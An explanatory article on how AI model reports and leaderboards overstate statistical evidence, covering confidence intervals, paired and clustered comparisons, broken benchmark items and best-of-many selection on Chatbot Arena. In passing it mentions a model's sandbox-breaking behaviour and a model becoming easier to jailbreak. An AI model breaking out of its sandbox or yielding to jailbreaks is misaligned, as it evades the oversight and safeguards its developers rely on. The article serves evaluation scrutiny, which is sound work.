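# How AI evaluation reports overstate statistical evidence, and the disclosure rules meant to prevent it

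## What does an AI evaluation report claim, and what makes its evidence strong?

A model report is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model publishes test results for that model. Model reports called system cards or model cards usually accompany a single new model, whereas those called risk reports argue how much danger a developer's models pose together. Some reports are long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in Google's model card for the model of that name and 217 in the accompanying safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics from health advice to deception and includes tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out numbered claims and uses them to support an overall assessment of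 risk. One claim is that Anthropic expects little harm from the misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) that it already knows about.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists policymakers, regulators, companies and individual consumers as readers of evaluation reports. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that claims based on benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed set of tasks) increasingly influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems.

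Developers also act on the results. Anthropic checks each new model for "CB-1" capabilities, which could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities, which could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model in the CB-1 class, and Anthropic chose its biological safeguards to match. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A low result can exempt a model from further testing. Under the policy Anthropic followed in August 2025, a model that was not "notably more capable" than its predecessor needed no new safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* reports that the model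 fell below that threshold but that Anthropic ran some tests voluntarily.

### From items to a score, and from a score to a claim

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, for example, covers 1,829 software vulnerabilities that people have already found and published. Each vulnerability is an *item*, meaning one question or task in a test, and a *run* is one complete pass of a model through all the items. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities, which is its score. The claim is that Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

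The score measures how the model did on 1,829 old vulnerabilities, but the claim is about work that nobody has yet given it. Anthropic also offers other evidence for the claim, including a report from an unnamed security firm that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. But going from a score to a claim like this is always an inference, and its strength depends on how the test was built and how much of the score is due to luck.

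Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample from an unlimited hypothetical pool of similar items. Readers want to know the model's average score over the whole pool. The observed score can differ from that average because the sample happens to be easy or hard, and because the model may answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Repeating the test reduces only the second source of error. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, Miller calculates that asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score (the square of its standard error, defined below) by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing the rest requires more items. In practice, test writers rarely draw their items at random, so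 these calculations give a minimum for the uncertainty.

### How far chance can move a score

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate such as a mean score. For items marked right or wrong, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. If a model answers 83 of 100 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points. Using four times as many items would halve the standard error.

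A *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The simplest version runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 76% to 90%. The Wilson method, which works better with small samples, gives about 74% to 89%, the same range that ISED gives for this example. The Wilson range contains the true success rates that could plausibly have produced 83 correct answers, meaning those within 1.96 standard errors of 83%, with the standard error calculated separately for each possible rate. The lowest such rate is 74.5%, where the standard error is 4.4 points, and the highest is 89.1%, where it is 3.1 points.

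The choice of method matters most when scores are near 0% or 100%. For a model that fails all 100 items, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval still extends to 3.7%.

ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluation were repeated with different but similar questions. This is slightly too optimistic. A second set of 100 questions has its own chance error, so the new score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

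The 1,829 items of CVE Rediscovery give a much tighter range around 89.6%, from about 88% to 91%, provided that the items are independent. Test items often aren't. Several questions about one passage tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error was three times as large as the figure that assumes independence. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, adds that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

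*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 50 on average, an evaluator who allows it 20 attempts has only a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one success.

### The conditions behind the number

A score also depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-6.2 Astra at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" for one of its launch comparisons. The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and collects its answers during a test. A model will usually score higher in a harness that lets it run its own code and read the error messages than in one that accepts only a written answer.

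Even a precise score means little without a comparison. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same test. A model's score of 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is more impressive if science undergraduates average 20% than if they also average 60%. An *uplift study* compares people working with an AI model to people working without it. For example, one group of novices might plan a laboratory procedure with the model and another with only an internet search engine. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

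Testimony from participants is weaker evidence. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario of a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They were estimating how they would have performed in a situation they had not been in, and people may be poor judges of that.

*Pre-registration* means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives an invented example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 58% would be much weaker evidence if the developer had chosen the 60% cutoff after seeing it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell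 short of the CB-2 threshold, but objected that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) partly addresses this by listing the evaluations that bear on each threshold separately from those it offers as additional information.

### Better, and not dangerous

Developers use scores to support two different claims: that a model is better than its rivals or predecessors, and that it is not dangerous. OpenAI made the first kind of claim in November 2026, when it said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113. Anthropic made the second kind when it judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2.

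Reports often claim both that a model is an advance and that its risks are familiar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model in one sentence as the most capable of its class and as no advance on Anthropic's capability frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains over Opus 4.8, then opens its risk assessment by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. These claims are consistent because Anthropic compares each model with a weaker predecessor to show progress and with a stronger model to show that the risk is familiar.

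A score that is too high or too low can overstate the evidence, depending on the claim. A claim that a model is superior needs a high score relative to its rivals, so reporting only the best of many runs or giving a rival less computing effort exaggerates it. A claim of safety relies on a low score on a test of dangerous skills. Weak prompts, too few attempts, and leaving on safeguards that an attacker might get round all help to produce a low score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether such a score reflects the limits of the model or of the methods used to elicit its skills.

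Small tests weaken capability claims and safety claims in different ways. If a developer boasts of a lucky high score on 50 items, anyone who calculates the confidence interval can see how uncertain the score is. But a developer who wants to find no dangerous capability benefits from a small test, because fewer attempts make it more likely that none succeeds. Trying every prompt and tool that might raise the score makes a safety test more rigorous, but it can inflate a capability result if the rival model does not get the same treatment.

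Whether a high score is favorable depends on the claim it is used to support, not on the test. A high refusal rate supports a claim of safety, so there is the same incentive to inflate results on tests of safeguards as on tests of skill. In cybersecurity, a high score is both a warning and a selling point. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement, says that misuse of cybersecurity capabilities could do serious damage, and also advertises Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world in this area.

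### What counts as misrepresentation

*Misrepresentation of statistical strength* means presenting a result, intentionally or not, in a way that makes it seem stronger evidence for a claim than the data warrant. Suppose a developer announces that its model "performs above 80%" because it answered 83 of 100 items correctly. The count is accurate, but the data are also compatible with a true accuracy of 75%.

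Overstating statistical evidence is different from fabricating data or measuring the wrong quantity. A developer that counted 71 correct answers and reported 83 would have published false data, which no error bar could correct. Stanford HAI separates a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which a tester cannot (such as intelligence). Ten thousand arithmetic problems would measure a model's accuracy at arithmetic to within about a percentage point, but would not show how intelligent it is. A report can both overstate its statistical evidence and measure the wrong quantity, and adding test items would address only the statistical problem.

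The definition leaves out intent because an overstated result misleads readers just as much when its author believes it. Outsiders can also compare a claim with its data but can seldom see its author's motive. Reports can mislead by mistake. In a correction dated six days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of a test (a token is a fragment of text). Readers of the first version would have thought that the model worked under a constraint it did not have. Nothing suggests the error was deliberate, and Anthropic published the correction itself. Overstatement can also come from habit. Miller describes an industry custom of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead is statistically significant.

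### The pressures on developers

Developers use test results to sell models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers performance, safety and prices in one announcement. In the June launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic called that model state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks and spoke of releasing it "both safely and quickly". McCaslin and colleagues argue that commercial schedules put in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure when they run and review dangerous-capability tests, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely.

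Developers sometimes report unfavorable results despite these pressures. Anthropic disclosed in its card for Opus 5.5 that, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak (talk out of its restrictions) before the company adjusted the model's refusals.

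The harder problem is that a developer usually picks the tests and the elicitation, sets the threshold and decides whether its own model has crossed it. For this reason, ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and some developers bring in outside testers. Three outside bodies, including METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. The developer still makes the final judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company holds its CB-2 verdict "with some uncertainty".

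Mowshowitz disputes a similar verdict on Mythos 5.2, that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz cites a then days-old METR estimate that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Two months earlier, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had pointed to the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's figure does not prove Anthropic wrong, because it is for a different internal model, though one Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. But an estimate just under 2, with an upper end of 3, could support either verdict, and Anthropic, which had a product to release, chose between them.

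## When is a difference between two scores only noise?

Suppose Model A answers 83 items correctly on a 100-item test and Model B answers 87 correctly on the same test. B may not be the better model, because a different sample of items, or a second run on the same ones, might have put A ahead. Miller treats test items as a random sample from a much larger pool, which makes it possible to calculate how easily that could happen.

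Miller writes a model's score on an item as s = x + ε, where x is its average over endlessly many attempts at that item and ε is the luck of one answer. Together the two parts determine the standard error of the mean score s̄ over n items:

SE = √[ Σ(s − s̄)² / n(n − 1) ]

For items marked right or wrong, this is practically the same as the formula in the previous section, and it gives 3.8 percentage points for A and 3.4 for B.

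### Unpaired and paired comparisons

A reader who has only the two published scores can combine their standard errors:

SE(B − A) = √[ SE(A)² + SE(B)² ]

The standard error of the gap here is 5.0 points. Dividing the 4-point gap by it gives a ratio, called z, of 0.8. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally good models would produce a z that far from zero only 5% of the time. They would produce a z at least 0.8 from zero about 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 6 points in A's favour to 14 in B's.

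This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this. For each item, the analyst subtracts A's score from B's, calls the difference d, and computes the standard error of the average difference:

SE(paired) = √[ Σ(d − d̄)² / n(n − 1) ]

Suppose both models solve the same 81 items, miss the same 11, and disagree on the other eight, with A alone solving two and B alone solving six. The scores are still 83 and 87, but a paired comparison, which uses these item-by-item results, lowers the standard error of the gap to 2.8 points and raises z to 1.4. Drawing an easy or hard set of items affects both models alike, so most of that variation cancels out in the difference between them. The evidence for B is stronger than it first appeared, though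 still short of the usual threshold. If the same percentages came from 1,000 items, z would be 2.5 unpaired and 4.5 paired.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' item scores on popular tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation in the invented example is about 0.7, the top of that range, so pairing will often help less than it does in the example. Outsiders can do the paired calculation only if the developer publishes item-by-item results or the correlation. Miller therefore recommends that reports comparing models give the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

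Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on two of them, a set of 164 programming problems and a set of 2,500 multilingual arithmetic questions. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the third, which has 5,000 mathematics problems. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant after the paired calculation, though a reader counting wins would choose Dreadnought.

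The unpaired formula also gives a rough check on OpenAI's claim of a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, where the two scores are based on 122 and 113 tasks. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, and both scores are between 20% and 80%, the standard error of the lead is between 5 and 7 points, so z is at most about 1. Partial credit for unfinished tasks would shrink the standard error, and a paired comparison on the tasks the two models shared might too. Without either, chance could easily produce a lead of that size.

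The same reasoning gives the number of items needed to detect a given gap. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, Miller's formula is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ², where δ is the gap and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. Miller sets V at 1/9, finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes actually gives a V of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 items. The example also leaves out the randomness in each model's answers. Adding the variance Miller uses for this elsewhere in the paper, 1/6 per model, to the corrected V raises the requirement to more than 3,600 items. Many tests of advanced skills have a few hundred items or fewer, so a 3-point lead on one is weak evidence unless the models agree on nearly every item.

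### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. When several items share a passage or a topic, Miller uses a clustered standard error. The analyst takes each item's deviation from the mean score, adds up the deviations within each cluster to get a total R, and computes

SE(clustered) = √(ΣR²) / n

If the items in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. The deviations add up if the model gets whole clusters right or wrong together, and each cluster then counts as little more than one item. To compare two models, the analyst applies the same calculation to the differences between their scores on each item.

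The tripled error on the reading test DROP, mentioned in the previous section, means its 9,622 questions about 588 passages carried about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Clustering increased its standard error by a factor of 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. If the model had always got a problem right in every language or in none, the factor would have been 3.2. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, which helps explain why clustering mattered so little there.

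A developer who ignores clustering therefore publishes error bars that are too short, and readers cannot tell by how much from the number of items. Miller thinks this probably happened with the reading-comprehension results in Meta's Llama 3 report, which was unusual in giving confidence intervals at all.

### What overlapping error bars show

Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, is a poor substitute for a test. In the 1,000-item version of the example, A scores 83%, with a 95% interval of 80.7% to 85.3%, and B scores 87%, with an interval of 84.9% to 89.1%. The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant even without pairing.

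Two 95% intervals of equal length stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. But the standard error of the gap is only √2 times that of either score, so the gap becomes significant at 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 standard errors. A gap between 2.77 and 3.92 is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. Separate bars for each model also don't show pairing, which can make the evidence stronger. A chart of the difference itself, with its own interval, avoids both problems.

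Shorter bars cause the opposite mistake. Many charts draw bars that extend one standard error to either side of the score, and only the label distinguishes them from 95% intervals. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that people tend to read it as close to certain. If two of these bars just touch, the gap is 2 standard errors and z is 1.4, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If two 95% intervals just touch, equally good models would show a gap at least that large only 0.6% of the time.

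Error bars are often unlabelled or vaguely labelled. Arawjo, who teaches computer science at the Université de Montréal, found that when AI companies' charts had error bars, they nearly always showed standard errors. Scale AI, a data company that runs leaderboards, called its bars only a "range". Anthropic described how it had computed some of its bars but gave no confidence level. METR's chart of how long a task AI models can complete was the only one he came across that plotted and labelled 95% intervals. Arawjo based these observations on charts he happened to see, not a survey, but anyone can check them. Doubling the length of a one-standard-error bar gives a rough 95% interval if the test is large enough for the normal approximation.

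### Small tests

The *normal approximation* assumes that the chance error in a mean score follows a bell curve. It rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which guarantees this only as the number of items grows large. Miller recommends the approximation, and nobody seriously disputes its use on tests with thousands of items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to its use on small, specialised tests. These are becoming more common because expert-written items are expensive. One competition-mathematics test they discuss has 15 problems.

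They checked the approximation by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and, for each one, generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but it means the intervals missed the true accuracy 50% more often than they should have.

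Most of the shortfall in coverage comes from perfect and zero scores, where the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as the previous section explained. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every possible score is equally likely. On a 100-item test, the two extreme scores occur about 2% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the missing 2.5 points. On a 10-item test they occur 2 times in 11, so a nominal 95% interval can contain the true accuracy at most 82% of the time. On a 3-item test the maximum is 50%. This matters because developers make many of their most important claims about very strong or very weak performance.

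*Bootstrapping*, a popular alternative, fails in the same way. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If a model answered all 20 items correctly, every new sample also contains 20 correct answers, so the interval has no width.

For a single model's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first assumes that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After k correct answers out of n, this gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the accuracy, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods put the lower end at about 84%, compared with 100% under the simple formula.

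In the simulations of clustered items and of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method tested fell short on small tests, including Miller's clustered standard error. When two models disagree on only a few items, the paired formula can make the evidence for the higher-scoring one look stronger than it is. In a variant of the opening example, A and B disagree on only four items and B gets all four right. The gap is still 4 points, but the paired formula now gives a z of 2.03, which is nominally significant. If the models were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, all four would still go the same way one time in eight. For the earlier split of two to six, the coin-toss calculation gives 29%, while the z of 1.4 implies 16%.

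The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is what most readers want to know. For scores of 83 and 87 treated as unpaired, the probability that B is better is about 78%. Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual objection, that such results depend on the starting assumption, by simulating models that tended to be strong or weak while the analysis still assumed every accuracy was equally likely. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. They decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it varies with the setting, and argue that no such threshold is needed when other methods work at every size.

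### This test, or tests like it

Suppose A and B each give the same answer every time they are given the same item. Then every rerun of this test will reproduce B's lead of 87 to 83, so the lead on these items has no random error. But whether B would also lead on 100 new items of the same kind is just as uncertain as before.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential items similar to those. When a report gives one percentage without stating which it means, readers are left to assume it is generalized accuracy.

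Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. The ordinary standard error suits generalized accuracy because it accounts for chance in which items ended up on the test. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed and only the model's answers vary. NIST's summary of the report shows that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can therefore correctly claim a significant lead on the test itself, while readers take it as evidence of greater skill, which the same data do not establish.

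Anthropic labelled the error bars that Arawjo criticised "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If this means that Anthropic resampled the model's repeated answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed, the bars show only the uncertainty in the model's accuracy on that benchmark. They would be shorter than error bars for the model's skill at problems of that kind in general.

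Repeated runs that agree closely can mislead in the same way. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get steadier results. Miller gives an example with true-or-false items on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At normal temperature, the variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between items and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets half the items right and the rest wrong. That randomness disappears, but the variance between items rises to 1/4. The standard error for generalized accuracy is therefore unchanged, and further runs can no longer reduce it. In practice, some variation between runs may remain even at zero temperature. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026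 research post, lists hardware and randomness in the test environment among the sources.

NIST prefers to estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest version sets the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to the AI model's ability plus the item's easiness. The method treats the items' easiness values as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread from the data. It fits all the results together, so every AI model's answers help to estimate how easy each item is.

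Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. Averaging over repeated answers to each item gave intervals of intermediate width. The mixed model's added precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. If a wrong assumption makes an interval narrow, the interval overstates the evidence. NIST asks evaluators to disclose these assumptions and says the method provides some ways to check them.

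The results also showed where the noise comes from, which an average score does not reveal. A group of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered the table questions more consistently from one attempt to the next, but their success varied more from question to question. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would do better to write new questions for "Penguins in a Table", while repeated attempts would help more on "Formal Fallacies".

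### Faulty items

NIST suggests that estimates of item difficulty can also help identify problematic questions. None of these confidence intervals account for such questions, because they cover only chance variation in which questions were drawn and assume that the marking is right. If the answer key is wrong, a larger test of the same quality produces a narrower interval around the wrong score.

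FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how large this error can be. At launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate at 7% and adopted 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026, Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

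The early estimates came from mathematicians checking each other's work on a random sample. This procedure is sound if the checkers notice the errors, but they appear to have missed most of them. At least one published conclusion depended on the error rate. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that repeated attempts by all the models it had tried would solve at most 70% of the problems in the three easier tiers. It allowed another 10% for faulty problems and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The later correction affected about 43% of the problems in those tiers. Using 43% instead of 10% in the same calculation leaves no problems to count as out of reach.

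Comparisons between models held up better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that rankings on the corrected version were similar, but scores rose for all models. One would expect this if most of the faulty problems marked every model's correct answer as wrong. Such errors lower all the scores together and most weaken claims about absolute performance, such as the claim that a model cannot yet do something.

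OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. In this programming test, a model reads a description of a change that developers made to real software and writes the code, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro that February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, as the replacement for an older test whose tasks had leaked into models' training data. For the audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

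Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Good code fails when hidden tests require details that the description never mentions, or when the description points towards the wrong behaviour. Incomplete code passes when the tests check too little. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With 731 independent items, the 95% interval around 80.3% extends about 3 points either way. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Those passes may reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or solutions the model saw in training, and they cannot be distinguished from real skill by the score alone. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

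## How does choosing which results to report inflate a score?

The error bars in the previous section are right only if a developer reports the score whatever it turns out to be. A developer that tests several versions and reports the highest score will, on average, report one that is too high. This is a *selection effect*, the bias that arises when someone reports a result because of its value. Leaving failed drug trials unpublished causes the same bias in medicine.

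Suppose a developer trains 27 versions of a model, each of which would answer exactly half of all possible items correctly, and tests each one on 500 items. The standard error of each score is 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 27 scores will average about 54.5%, which is two standard errors too high. The usual 95% interval around 54.5% runs from 50.1% to 58.9%, so it misses the true value of 50%. An interval around the best score will lie entirely above the true value about half the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

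The first few versions bring most of the gain. Picking the better of two adds 1.3 points on average, the best of ten adds 3.4, and the best of a hundred adds only 5.6.

In practice, versions of one model share most of their training and take the same test, so their errors are correlated. As in a paired comparison, the shared error raises or lowers all 27 scores together, so it doesn't add to the inflation from picking the highest. If the correlation is ρ, the inflation is the figure for independent errors multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 27 versions, it falls from 4.5 points with independent errors to 3.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.4 at 0.9.

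The versions may also differ in real ability, in which case part of the gain is real. If their true accuracies vary as much as the chance errors do, the winner's score will on average be 6.3 points above the family's mean, with half of that gap due to ability and half to luck. Testing the winner again on new items would show how much of the gap is real.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method in which one AI model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

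Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let a few developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They used records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, which appear under code names, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private models from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for vision tasks.

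"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not measure how much Meta gained, because the scores of Meta's 27 models were not available. It reports a simulation of the gain instead, starting from versions with an average rating of 1,200. Its summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, but its main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. These figures conflict, because picking the best of 20 versions cannot gain less on average than picking the best of 10.

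They also ran a small experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the size of the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary choice of how widely ratings could vary. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as votes accumulated. It also points out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

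A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would average about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it would average about 25 points too high. The errors are nearly independent because each version meets different prompts and voters. The objection is right that the gap between the identical copies was noise, but noise is enough to inflate a published score. A developer that may keep the higher of two noisy ratings will on average publish one that is too high, in this case by about 6 points.

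The rest of the dispute is about what counts as inflation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operator's case, distinguishes chance error from real differences between versions and treats finding the best version as one purpose of a benchmark. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, for example, scored 38 points apart, which is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters may really have preferred one of them.

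That defence works only if the developer releases the version that earned the score. Meta did not clearly meet that condition with Llama 4. The leaderboard's operator said in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to please human voters. The operator then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

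Private testing also gives companies data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, so the result does not show what a model would gain on Arena itself.

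Singh and colleagues asked for two main changes to private testing: publishing every score, and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in after release. The company has since been renamed Arena, and its policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), drops the threshold of 10. Arena now marks any model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. Developers must also confirm in writing that a model they preview publicly on Arena is identical to the one they will release.

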